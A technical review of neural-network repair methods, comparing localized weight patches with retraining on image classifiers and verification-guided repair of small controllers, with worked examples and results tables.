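The test set contains 10,000 images, so every 10 corrections add 0.1 percentage points to accuracy. At every step, REASSURE's gain matched the number of images it was given to repair. Accuracy on the other images did not change visibly after rounding. The patch corrected every image in its repair set, broke essentially nothing and corrected essentially no unseen failures.

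Two different digits rarely fall into the same linear region, because a 784-pixel image can switch a network's units on and off in so many combinations. A REASSURE patch for a digit therefore works like a lookup table, correcting that image and rarely any other. In the tests with 20 and 50 failures, retraining got about 20 more images right than REASSURE, so it did correct a few that it had not been given. The decoupled patch for 100 images corrected all 100 but lowered total accuracy by 1.9 points, so the network must have lost about 290 correct answers on the other images.

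Confining each patch to a linear region is less limiting when the network has few inputs and a rule defines the failures. Fu and Li also repaired a simplified aircraft-advisory network with three inputs. They listed all 87 linear regions where it broke a rule and patched every one, which left no unseen violations of that rule. The repaired network's accuracy was 97.8% on the training data, compared with 97.9% for the original network on its test data.

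### Why the damage varies so much

Sotoudeh and Thakur reported zero drawdown, but Fu and Li found that accuracy fell when they applied decoupled patches to the same simplified network. Patching the first hidden layer to correct all 87 regions reduced accuracy to 85.6%. With 20 or 50 regions in the repair set, accuracy was about 83%.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. Sotoudeh and Thakur had patched the last layer, but when Fu and Li did the same, accuracy fell further, to 70.5%. Their rule required the advisory "strong right" when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. They checked for side effects in 79 regions where the network correctly advised "strong left" for aircraft approaching from the right. Last-layer patches for 20 or more regions broke 66% of these, which is consistent with the patches having raised the score for "strong right" in general.

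The simplified network is also smaller, with about 3,000 parameters compared with 13,350 in the ACAS Xu network, so changing it to satisfy a new requirement may be more likely to alter its other behavior.

The test sets probably matter more. Fu and Li measured accuracy over the network's training data, which covers many kinds of encounter. Sotoudeh and Thakur sampled correct points much as they sampled violations, and apparently judged both by a single safety rule. A patch could pass that test and still change the advisories in encounters the rule doesn't cover.

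The repair sets also differed in how much correct behavior they included. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ten slices produced more than 150,000 key points, and the network already obeyed the rule on nearly all the sampled points, so most constraints preserved existing behavior. Fu and Li gave the solver only regions where the network failed, so their constraints didn't preserve any correct outputs.

A later comparison supports the last two explanations. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that broke a different rule. Decoupled patches corrected an average of 97.3% of 5,000 unseen violations but changed the advisory at 88.8% of 5,000 separate test points. On one of these networks, which Sotoudeh and Thakur had repaired without any drawdown, the patch corrected 90.5% of unseen violations and changed 94.9% of advisories.

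These test points have no correct labels, so Chi and colleagues counted every changed advisory, whether or not the new one was worse. The repair set also appears to have consisted of 500 violations with no correct points. Even with these caveats, a patch that changes nearly every advisory preserves little of the network's behavior. CARE, a method that modifies the neurons it identifies as responsible and offers no guarantee, corrected 95.5% of the unseen violations and changed only 13.4% of the advisories. In this case, the exact patch generalized only slightly better than the approximate one and changed far more advisories.

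REASSURE changed 85.1% of the advisories in the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with its guarantee. The guarantee requires g to be steep enough, and it might not have been, but Chi and colleagues don't explain the result.

### Exact patches that keep the original architecture

Decoupling doubles the number of parameters and REASSURE adds a patch network, so neither keeps the network's original structure. APRNN, the method presented in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), does keep it. APRNN changes the weights of one layer and the constants b in that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, it adds constraints that fix which units are on for each input in the repair set.

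These extra constraints make the method fast but rule out valid patches that would have to switch a unit on or off, so a patch may exist even when the solver finds no solution. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, APRNN failed on many repair sets for a small digit classifier, although decoupled patches corrected every image in those sets.

In an example from Tao and colleagues, a one-input network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, but both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The solver changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output layer's constant from −0.5 to −0.2, which brings the outputs to exactly 0.1 and −0.1. The changed weight feeds a unit that is off for every positive input, so it has no effect there. But the constant affects every input, so changing it raises the output by 0.3 for all positive x, even though both failures were at negative x.

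Usman and colleagues' NNrepair also keeps the architecture when it merges its corrections into one network. To repair the last layer, it identifies five suspicious weights for each class, then solves for new values using five misclassified and five correctly classified images of that class, sometimes with extra correctly classified images. With larger repair sets, the solver often found no solution.

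Usman and colleagues tested solver-based repair on a digit classifier with a backdoor, which they had planted by training it to answer "7" whenever an image had a white square in one corner. Before the repair, the network classified 10.4% of unseen marked digits correctly, roughly the share of digits that are sevens. Changing at most 50 weights raised this to 55.9%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about 3 points. This version was chosen for its test result from four that used different numbers of extra correct images. The other three scored between 49.5% and 52.5%.

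The marked digits all fail because of the same visible mark, which may explain why a patch based on so few images generalized. But a shared cause was not enough on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of repair, applied to the same kind of backdoor, raised accuracy on marked photographs only from 15.9% to 19.7%.

The researchers also repaired a digit classifier against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Accuracy on unseen adversarial digits rose from 28.4% to 38.8%, while accuracy on ordinary digits again fell by about 3 points. NNrepair's constraints guarantee correct labels only for the few images they include, so these gains are experimental results, like Arachne's. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends architecture-preserving repair to newer image classifiers, again with a guarantee for the images in the repair set.

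### Confinement against reach

Chi and colleagues' tests on digits directly compare three methods that differ in how they balance correcting unseen failures against preserving correct outputs. In the tests below, the repair set held 50 adversarial digits, in which no pixel was changed by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. All three methods corrected all 50. The table shows the share of other adversarial versions of the same 50 digits that each patch corrected, with the drawdown on ordinary digits in parentheses.

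| Network | Decoupled patch | APRNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | 24.2% (71.3) | 32.0% (50.9) | 2.4% (0.0) |
| Large fully connected | 52.6% (6.7) | 44.2% (13.9) | 3.4% (0.0) |
| Convolutional | 53.0% (1.0) | 41.0% (0.1) | 10.4% (0.0) |

REASSURE did no measurable damage but corrected few even of these close variations. Decoupled patches and APRNN corrected many more. Tao and colleagues report that APRNN generalizes better than the other two methods, but here it did better than decoupled patches on only one of the three networks.

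The tradeoff between generalization and accuracy depends heavily on the network. On the convolutional network, decoupled patches corrected more than half of the unseen versions and lowered accuracy by only one point. On the small network, they corrected about half as many, yet lowered accuracy by 71 points. Perhaps a better network separates its classes more widely and leaves room for the patch.

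The effect of a larger repair set also depended on the network. When the repair set for the convolutional network grew from 50 digits to 1,000, decoupled patches corrected 90.3% of the unseen versions, with a drawdown of 2.4 points. On the large fully connected network, the share corrected stayed near 50%.

The most extreme results came from VGG19, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.4% accuracy. Under the larger of two limits on pixel changes, APRNN's drawdown rose from 24.0 to 82.1 points as the repair set grew from 50 adversarial photographs to 1,000, leaving the network at about 11% accuracy, close to chance for ten classes. Yet the network classified all 1,000 repaired photographs correctly, along with 70.7% of other adversarial versions of them, so testing only variations of the repaired photographs would have made the patch look successful.

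Chi and colleagues attacked the patched networks again, looking for new adversarial versions of the same 50 corrected digits. For each combination of method and network in the table, the attack succeeded on at least 49 of the 50. Repairing one image exactly does little to protect the images around it, because none of the three methods can practically cover a whole neighborhood in 784 dimensions.

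Fu and Li suggest extending REASSURE's patches to images with similar features by confining each patch to a region of activations at a late layer instead of a region of pixel values. They repaired a version of AlexNet, an older photograph classifier, this way. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 82.5% after ten repairs and to 81.3% after 50, compared with 68.9% after 50 repairs with a decoupled patch to the last layer. The drop is small but no longer zero, as one would expect if the patch now reaches other images. Fu and Li did not measure whether it also corrected unseen failures.

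Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, seems to avoid this trade-off, but its digit tests don't measure generalization. PatchPro leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small patch network for each repaired image and its neighborhood, meaning every image within the allowed pixel changes. A verification tool computes an upper limit on how far each rival class's score could exceed the correct class's score in that neighborhood, and training continues until the limit is below zero for every rival. In the digit tests, PatchPro corrected 100% of the unseen adversarial versions with no drawdown. All of those versions came from neighborhoods that PatchPro had been given, so the result confirms its guarantee for those neighborhoods.

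For images outside these neighborhoods, PatchPro applies the patches trained for the class the original network assigns. This can hardly change the label of an ordinary photograph, because the patches reinforce that class. When Chi and colleagues tested protection against new attacks, they chose the patches using the original network's label for the clean photograph, then applied the same patches to the attacked versions. The patched VGG19 withstood attacks on 93.4% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and another classifier, ResNet18, on 88.3%.

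Both figures equal the networks' accuracy on clean photographs, as one would expect if the patches simply push every attacked photograph back to the label the network gives its clean version. In use, an attacked photograph arrives without its clean version, so the system would first have to work out that label. Chi and colleagues propose using a separate method to detect attacked images and recover their correct class. How well PatchPro works beyond its repair set would then depend on how well that method works.

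## Choosing between a localized patch and retraining

The experiments so far don't settle whether an engineer with a set of counterexamples should patch a few weights or retrain the whole network. On the foggy digits, fine-tuning all the weights usually generalized better than an exact patch, but Arachne's patches removed far more of the targeted errors than Apricot's retraining did. These experiments used different data, networks and measures. When You et al. ran 16 repair methods on the same tests, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected about twice as many unseen failures, on average, as methods that change selected neurons.

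### The comparison of 16 methods

Six of the methods change the whole network. Apricot and Editable Training alter how it learns, while the other four add or select training images, mostly guided by the failures. Two methods, 3M-DNN and REASSURE, work on a layer or another part of the network. 3M-DNN uses a verification tool to search for minimal changes. The remaining eight, including Arachne, NeuRecover and CARE, look for suspicious neurons or weights and change only those.

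You et al. tested the methods on five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers and ran each method three times per dataset. Because they kept the repair, validation and test data separate, the repair rates measure generalization to unseen failures.

The repair rates below are shares of the failing inputs, not of all test inputs as the paper's printed formula implies.

| Part changed | Methods | Usable combinations of method and dataset | Relative change in accuracy | Failures corrected | All inputs broken (negative flips) |
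|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6 | 25 of 30 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 6 of 10 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | 8 | 32 of 40 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

You et al. report that only 11 of the 63 usable combinations corrected more than 5% of the failures without losing accuracy, and that 10 of those were whole-network methods. But their results table contains 12 such cases, 11 of them whole-network, and seven of the 12 involve the small digit classifier. The table also implies an average repair rate of about 17.8% for whole-network methods, which would make those methods' lead larger than the stated 14.82% suggests.

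The averages, however, leave out the worst failures of retraining. You and colleagues excluded any combination that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and all five that did so were whole-network methods: three used Editable Training, and Apricot and HybridRepair accounted for one each, both on ImageNet. Counting each as a loss of exactly 10% would turn the average gain of 0.17% into a loss of about 1.5%, which is worse than the neuron-level average. The exclusion is reasonable, because an engineer with a validation set would notice such a loss and discard the network. But it makes the table's average for retraining better than an engineer should expect from a first attempt.

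Changing only a few weights did not reliably limit new errors either. I-REPAIR uses gradients to find the weights that most affect the failures, then trains only those. On CIFAR-10 it corrected 19.6% of the failures, or about 135 of 689, but 7.4% of all test images, or about 368 of 5,000, went from correctly to incorrectly classified. GenMuNN caused no new errors on four of the five datasets because it left every failure there uncorrected.

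Whole-network methods can also overfit in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to representative failures, achieved some of the largest gains in accuracy but made the network easier to fool with adversarial images on every dataset. You et al. suspect that it had too few failing images to learn from.

### Why whole-network methods did better

You et al. suggest that because neurons work together, changing only a few disrupts how they interact and fits the patch to local features, whereas retraining can adjust all of them jointly. They did not test this directly. A direct test would train only the selected weights in one run and the whole network in another, using the same images, so that the runs differed only in the number of adjustable weights.

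The difference in data might explain much of the result. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of training images along with the failures constrains the network's behavior on all those images, while a search-based patch may use only a few hundred images that the network already handles correctly. Tuning might also matter. You et al. generally kept each method's published settings, but they mention searching for suitable settings when they adapted retraining methods to new datasets. If the neuron-level methods weren't tuned similarly, the comparison favored retraining.

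Repair rates were also lower on larger networks:

| Dataset | Network | Layers | Classes | Accuracy before repair | Average repair rate of neuron-level methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.9% | 12.9% |
| UTKFace faces | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.3% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10S, partly in gray | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.5% | 5.1% |
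| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 2.7% |

The decline also occurred with Apricot, which does not make local patches. It corrected more than 70% of the failures on digits but only 2.6% on CIFAR-10S. These results don't establish that network size caused the decline, because each dataset had just one network and the tasks became harder as the networks grew. More classes make repair harder, since changing a wrong label always corrects it when there are two classes but usually gives another wrong label when there are 1,000.

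### Mixed failures and single types of error

These repair rates are far below the 74.7% that Ishimoto and colleagues report for RepTran and the 47% to 78% that Arachne achieved on common CIFAR-10 errors, most likely because the tasks differ. In the study by You and colleagues, each method had to correct whatever the network got wrong. The higher rates come from patches that each targeted one type of error, which a single shift in the scores can often correct.

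This explanation is an inference, because You et al. did not test single types of error. Arachne's results support it, since Arachne corrected 5.4% of unseen CIFAR-10 failures in the comparison by You et al., close to the roughly 7% in its original experiment with mixed failures. RepTran's results come from a 12-block vision transformer, so a large network doesn't by itself prevent a high repair rate.

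The same patch can produce both kinds of result. RepTran's best patch corrected 20 of 21 targeted failures but caused errors on about 80 images the network had classified correctly. The network originally misclassified 882 of 10,000 test images. If the patch corrected nothing else, its repair rate by You and colleagues' measure would be 20 of 882, or 2.3%, and accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points. It would rank among the poor performers in their comparison, even though it corrected nearly all the failures it targeted.

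Even for a single type of error, it isn't clear that changing very few weights helps. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with a simple alternative from PRoViT, the repair method of Nawas, Tao and Thakur. This alternative fine-tunes all the weights in the same part of the transformer until the model handles every failure in the repair set correctly. Averaged over the 18 tests, its repair rate on unseen failures was 10% higher than RepTran's in relative terms, its break rate was 20% higher, and it took 84% less time.

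Ishimoto and colleagues attribute this speed to overfitting the repair set. The higher break rate is a form of overfitting, but the alternative corrected at least as many unseen failures, so incomplete fixing was not a problem. A second version fine-tuned briefly, then used a solver to correct the remaining failures. Compared with RepTran, it had a 5% higher repair rate and a 20% lower break rate, but took 51% longer. It therefore makes sense to try fine-tuning one layer before searching for a few hundred weights to repair.

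### Using failures to choose training data

Whole-network methods need not train on the failures alone. FSGMix, for example, avoids localization and uses the failures to decide how to distort the training images. Ren, Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, where they argued that fault localization is "futile" in networks with complex connections because a faulty weight's influence spreads so widely. They offered no experiment to support this. RepTran clearly outperformed random weight selection in a transformer, which has many such connections, and this is evidence against the strongest form of their claim.

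For each failing image, FSGMix looks for a mixture of distortions, such as rotation and changes in contrast, that makes the network classify the image correctly. It then fits a probability distribution to these mixtures, draws new mixtures from it and applies them to the training images. During fine-tuning, the network learns to give each original image and its distorted copies the same label.

Ren and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 test images in one particular way and collected those the network then got wrong. They used 1,000 of these failures for repair and the rest for testing:

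| Method | Unseen failures corrected, using failures only | Unseen failures corrected, using failures and original training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| AugMix (random distortions) | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| FSGMix | 26.9% | 27.2% |

So ordinary fine-tuning overfitted badly even with 1,000 failures that shared a cause, and varying the images helped more than adding the original training data. When Ren and colleagues distorted images in three other ways, the network repaired with FSGMix using only the failures got about 22% right for each distortion. They did not report accuracy on clean images, so the table doesn't show whether the repairs reduced it. They also appear to have kept the network with the best test accuracy, which would make the reported rates somewhat too high.

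In You and colleagues' comparison, FSGMix raised accuracy slightly on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it corrected only about two of the 689 failures. These failures were ordinary misclassifications and probably shared no distortion that the method could reproduce.

*DeepRepair* (2020) uses a related approach, transferring the visual style of failing images to the training images. It reports better accuracy on the targeted kind of image corruption without harm to clean images or to other corruptions. In the comparison, it broke an average of 0.48% of test images, the same as Arachne, so retraining with carefully chosen data can be as conservative as a local patch.

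### Predicting the outcome before the repair

Trying several methods takes time, so an engineer would like to know in advance which inputs a patch will correct and which it will break. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks* (2023), Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried to predict this from the original network's outputs. They used Arachne to make nine patches, for the three most common errors on each of three datasets, and recorded the outcome for every test image. They trained simple classifiers on four measures of the network's confidence.

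The network's confident errors were hard to repair, and correct answers with ambiguous scores were likely to break, as expected if patches mainly move the boundaries between classes. Predictions of which inputs would break were better than predictions of which would be corrected, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.931 and 0.768 (0.5 is chance).

In the prediction test, the best damage predictor found 92% of the correct inputs that broke, and 86% of the inputs it flagged did break. However, the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the correct inputs were ones that broke. The figures imply that the predictor also flagged about 15% of the inputs that did not break. At that rate, if a patch breaks only 1% of correct inputs, only about 6% of the flagged inputs would break. The predictor could still help an engineer choose which correct inputs to add to the repair set, but it could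 not reliably identify which ones would break.

The study also made its patches using the test images, and it used results from the same nine patches both to train and to test the predictors. It therefore doesn't show that the predictors would work for a new network. *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covered four repair methods and ten datasets. Its predictions selected a method that met the developer's needs in 16 of 24 cases and saved an average of 16% of the time compared with a naive approach. The saving is useful, but the selected method fell short in the other eight cases, so the engineer still has to test the patch.

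### What industrial users require

You et al. cite interviews in which practitioners said they don't use these methods because they doubted results from inconsistent or flawed tests and worried that a repair would harm properties other than accuracy. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2023) describes a stricter demand at Fujitsu. Many customers are not software experts and expect that updating a network, like updating conventional software, will not break what already works.

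The researchers distinguish two versions of this requirement. The weaker version requires that overall accuracy not fall, while the stronger requires that the network still correctly classify every input of the repaired class that it classified correctly before. They tested both on a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes, using 10,186 company images and a simplified NeuRecover. They had to simplify the method because the original needs the network's training history, which nobody had saved.

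The experiments covered 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. For partly hidden cars, the repairs could keep overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid regressions on individual images. For cars seen from the front or back, the repairs met both requirements but improved accuracy only slightly. The gain was even smaller when such views were rare in training and became common later. When the search allowed no regressions on either the training or test images, the number of repairs fell to zero or one, and some searches returned almost the original weights.

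Doubling the sample of correctly classified images to be preserved, from 500 to 1,000, increased the number of regressions. This was probably because the fitness function used the share of images preserved, so each broken image lowered the fitness half as much. One setting avoided this problem by giving a fitness of zero to any patch that broke a sampled image.

Even that rule protects only the sampled images. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee no regressions on unknown data, though customers may still value a guarantee for known cases. They also chose the settings by hand and highlighted those with the fewest regressions on the test set, so new images would probably reveal more regressions. Even if a patch breaks none of 1,000 independent images that the network had classified correctly, the 95% upper limit on its break rate is about 0.3%.

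### When a local patch is reasonable

A patch makes the most sense when the engineer can't retrain properly. A company that bought its traffic-sign network may lack the training data and have only a few hundred labeled photographs of its own. Fine-tuning every weight on so few photographs risks losing behavior they don't cover. A local patch carries the same risk, as I-REPAIR's results show, so the engineer still needs photographs of many kinds of sign that the network already classifies correctly, to constrain the patch and to test it.

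Urgency is another reason to patch, if the failures are of one type and do much more harm than the errors the patch will introduce. RepTran's best patch caused errors on about four previously correct images for each targeted failure it corrected. Assuming the test images reflect actual use, such a patch is worthwhile only if a targeted error does more than about four times as much harm as a typical new one. Missing a stop sign could easily be that harmful, unlike mistaking one kind of flower for another.

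However, local patching is not always faster than retraining. On ImageNet, Arachne took under 8 hours and FSGMix about 26, but I-REPAIR took 144. On CIFAR-10, FSGMix took 13 minutes and Arachne 19.

An engineer who mainly wants to avoid regressions can choose a conservative method and accept that it will correct few failures. REASSURE suits a short list of inputs that must be right, since it barely affects anything else. The engineer can also keep the old network and combine its answers with those of the repaired one. You et al. tried this in five cases, for example by averaging the two networks' confidence in each class. It reduced regressions while keeping accuracy relatively high, but it requires running two networks for every input.

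The case for changing weights directly is strongest when the fault has a known form. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied previously working vision networks that were damaged while being moved to a new system, for example because a layer's weights were stored in the wrong order or the input images had red and blue swapped. An AI agent repaired 123 of the 162 damaged networks and left all 21 undamaged ones alone. None of its edits lowered a network's score by more than 0.03 points, whereas fine-tuning on a few hundred labeled images often did harm.

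When the kind of fault was known, a script repaired 30 of 48 networks, almost as many as the agent's 33. These repairs may change every weight in a layer, but they reverse one specific mistake. An engineer whose network starts misreading stop signs after an update should therefore check the image format and the stored weights before patching or retraining it.

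## Repairing controllers by repeated verification and patching

Testing a patch on a sample of inputs can show that errors are rare, but not that there are none. If the requirement is a precise rule and the network is small enough, an engineer can use a verifier. This program either proves that the network obeys the rule on every input in a stated set or returns a counterexample. In counterexample-guided repair, the verifier finds a counterexample, a repair method patches the network, and these steps repeat until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

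### The loop and what a clean check proves

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat both steps as optimization problems. Let s(x, θ) be a score that is zero or higher if a network with weights θ meets the requirement on input x, and negative if it doesn't. In each round, the verifier looks for the input in the stated set with the lowest score. If that score is negative, the input joins the list of counterexamples x₁, …, xₙ. The repair step then solves

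minimize J(θ) subject to s(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n,

where J is a cost, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights. For a localized patch, only the chosen weights in θ may change.

The full requirement is that s(x, θ) ≥ 0 for every x in the set, which usually means infinitely many constraints. Each round imposes only the few that correspond to known counterexamples. If the loop ends, its patch also minimizes the repair objective under the full requirement, because adding constraints can never lower the minimum. If the repair step finds only a local minimum, the patch is only locally optimal.

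Passing the final verification proves that the network meets the stated requirement on every input in the stated set. The engineer therefore doesn't need a generalization set to check for remaining violations of that requirement within that set. But verification doesn't measure how well the network does its job or cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

One aircraft-advisory rule in Boetius and colleagues' experiments requires the network never to rank "clear of conflict" last when the other aircraft is distant and slow. A network that always ranked it second to last and recommended a sharp turn would satisfy this rule. The researchers therefore measured performance separately, by comparing each repaired network with the original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs.

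### Whether the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues asked whether the loop always stops after finitely many rounds. The first four rows below assume that the verifier returns the worst violation in the set:

| What the loop repairs | Inputs covered by the requirement | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, linear requirement | A fixed range for each input | Yes |
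| Neural network | Bounded set | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded set | No |
| Any model, if the verifier returns any violation it finds | Any set | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation is always at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, and the repair step keeps every corner on its list correct, so the loop eventually runs out of new corners to add. The same argument works for a single unit, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases. In a network with several layers, the worst violation can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

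The last row matters in practice because most verifiers stop at the first violation they find. Suppose a model computes θ − x, and its output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The smallest θ that works is 1. The repair step starts from θ = 0 and always chooses the smallest θ that corrects the known counterexamples. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, θ becomes 1/6. If it then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always staying below 1/2, θ follows those values and never reaches 1, because each patch corrects the counterexamples found so far but no larger x. If the verifier instead returned the worst violation, x = 1, the repair would finish in one round.

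In another example, the loop may change only one parameter, θ, which is the constant in one of the network's two hidden units. The network's two outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real input x. The repair objective favors values of θ of at least 2. In that range, correcting a counterexample at x requires θ to be at least x + 3, but the network then fails at larger values of x. The loop therefore raises θ forever, even though lowering it to 1 would satisfy the requirement everywhere. A loop that keeps finding counterexamples therefore doesn't prove that the chosen weight can't fix the fault.

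In practice the loop does better than these examples suggest. Boetius and colleagues repaired digit classifiers, aircraft-advisory networks and two kinds of smaller network, changing all the weights. Some repairs failed, but the researchers reported in a talk on the work that they never saw the loop fail to terminate. For the digit and aircraft networks, stopping at the first violation often took more rounds but was usually faster overall, because each round took less time. However, each digit requirement covered only slight alterations of 25 training images, and the researchers call requirements of this size irrelevant in practice.

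They also tested 100 linear models that predict where an entry is stored in a database. Each model has two parameters, and its error must stay within a limit. Because the worst violations are at the corners, a single exact calculation could replace the loop and find a repair whenever one exists. With the stricter limit, 72% of the models met the requirement after this calculation, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing loop-based methods. No choice of parameters could bring the remaining 28% within the limit. When a loop failed on any other model, it had missed a valid repair.

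### What new counterexamples reveal

After each round, the verifier searches inputs that the repair step never used, so a new counterexample shows that the latest patch overfitted the earlier ones. If the original network also fails on the new counterexample, the fix was incomplete. Otherwise, the repair caused a regression. In the θ − x example, the original model fails for every x above zero, so every new counterexample results from an incomplete fix.

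New counterexamples can also alternate between regions. Majd and colleagues warn that adding counterexamples from one region to the training data can reduce accuracy in another, a problem they call "oscillations". An engineer who sees this could try changing different weights, or changing more of them.

The verifier searches for failures instead of sampling at random, so the number of counterexamples it finds doesn't measure how often the network fails. The verifier will return a counterexample in the next round whether a patch leaves one extremely rare failure or thousands of common ones. If the engineer runs out of time before a check finds no counterexamples, they still need a random test set to measure the failure rate.

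### Why controllers are harder

A controller is a network that repeatedly observes the state of a system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and chooses an action. The action affects the next state, which becomes the next input. Unlike a patch to an image classifier, a patch to a controller therefore changes which inputs the network later receives, so correcting one decision can lead to states where the controller has never been tested.

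A system whose state is a single number, x, shows the difficulty. The next state is x′ = 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's action, and the original controller uses u = −0.5x. The controller must bring x from 2 to at most 1 in one step, and x must never go below 0. The original controller fails the first requirement because it brings x from 2 to only 1.4.

An engineer could add a constant of −0.4 to the action or change the multiplier, called the gain, from −0.5 to −0.7. Each patch changes one number, and both give the same action at the counterexample, u = −1.4. Their later effects differ:

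| Step | Original: u = −0.5x | Constant added: u = −0.5x − 0.4 | Gain changed: u = −0.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.686 | −0.19 | 0.25 |

The constant corrects the counterexample but breaks the second requirement at the third step. With the new gain, the state halves at every step, so it never goes below zero. Testing only the decision at x = 2 would not distinguish the two patches, and neither would simulating only two steps.

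A second round of the loop shows why the constant is the wrong parameter to change. At the new counterexample, x = 0.3, the action must be at least −0.36 to keep the next state from going below zero. If only the constant changes, it must be at least −0.21 to correct this counterexample and at most −0.4 to correct the first, so no value corrects both. Changing only the gain, to any value from −1.2 to −0.7, corrects both.

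The first patch also produced the second counterexample. With the new gain, a system that starts at 2 never visits 0.3, so a repair loop can work on states that the final controller doesn't reach from the stated starting point.

Sometimes the decision that needs correcting also comes long before the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives the example of a car approaching an obstacle so fast that no action can now prevent a collision. Patching the last decision is useless, so the repair has to make the car brake earlier.

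### Changing a robot controller's last layer

Majd and colleagues repaired a controller that steers a small simulated robot from a starting area to a goal. The network takes the robot's position and heading, has two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The researchers then required the robot to avoid a circular obstacle and changed only the last layer, which has 20 weights and two biases.

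To avoid reasoning about whole trajectories, they replaced "never enter the obstacle" with a condition on each action. Let h be the squared distance from the robot to the obstacle's center minus the squared radius, so h is positive outside the obstacle. Each action must keep the rate of change of h at or above −γh, for a chosen number γ. The robot can approach quickly from far away but must slow its approach as h nears zero. A robot that always meets the condition never enters the obstacle.

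The condition is linear in the action, so a solver can handle it exactly, as in other last-layer repairs. A second condition required the robot to keep moving toward the goal, but it could be relaxed where it conflicted with safety. The repair used 100 reference trajectories, and the largest change to any weight was 2.45. In the simulations that Majd and colleagues plotted, the repaired controller avoided the obstacle, slowed down near it, and behaved much like the original elsewhere.

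This is the closest of the controller experiments to a localized weight patch, but it gives little evidence of generalization. The researchers imposed the conditions only on sampled states, so there is no guarantee that the conditions hold between those states, and they report no separate test from unseen starting positions. They sometimes found it impossible to repair the last layer, but did not have this problem with hidden layers.

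### Protecting starting states that already work

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, focused on regressions. They divided the possible starting states into small regions and used a verifier to find regions from which the controller always succeeds. If the verifier approves a region, the controller succeeds from every starting state in it, but the verifier may fail to approve some safe regions. They also simulated 100 random starting states per region to find failures.

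The paper's method, ISAR, searches for a repair by adding random noise to the weights. It usually keeps changes that improve the failing trajectories, and sometimes keeps changes that make them slightly worse so that the search doesn't get stuck. However, it rejects any change that makes a sampled trajectory from a protected region fail. Once the search has repaired a region, it protects that region too. ISAR changes every weight, so its results are about repairing controllers in general, not about changing only a few weights.

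One task was to keep an underwater vehicle between 10 and 50 meters from a pipe for 30 seconds, using a network with 1,185 parameters. The other was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley, using a network with 337 parameters. The researchers also ran the search without protection:

| Task | Search | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost | Verified regions, before and after |
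|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR | 730 of 896 | 0 of 141 | 141, 173 |
| Underwater vehicle | Unprotected | 730 of 896 | 9 of 141 | 141, 132 |
| Mountain Car | ISAR | 123 of 523 | 0 of 366 | 366, 469 |
| Mountain Car | Unprotected | 189 of 523 | 29 of 366 | 366, 485 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions on the first task, but it reduced the number by a third on Mountain Car. A version that used gradients instead of random changes found no acceptable patch for either task.

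"Repaired" here means that the controller succeeded from the same 100 starting states that the search used, so the repair rates don't measure generalization. The verifier provides better evidence, because it covers every starting state in a region. For the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by only 32, so the verifier confirmed at most 32 of the 730 repairs. The rest may be sound, since the verifier can fail to confirm a sound repair, but nobody tested them from new starting states. On Mountain Car, the number of verified regions rose by 103, so the verifier confirmed most of the 123 repairs.

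The Mountain Car counts also suggest a regression that the table doesn't show. Before the repair, 11 regions had no sampled failures but had not passed verification, so ISAR didn't protect them. Repairing 123 of the original 523 regions with failures should have left 400, but 410 contained failures afterward. The search lost no verified region, so the extra ten must have come from those 11.

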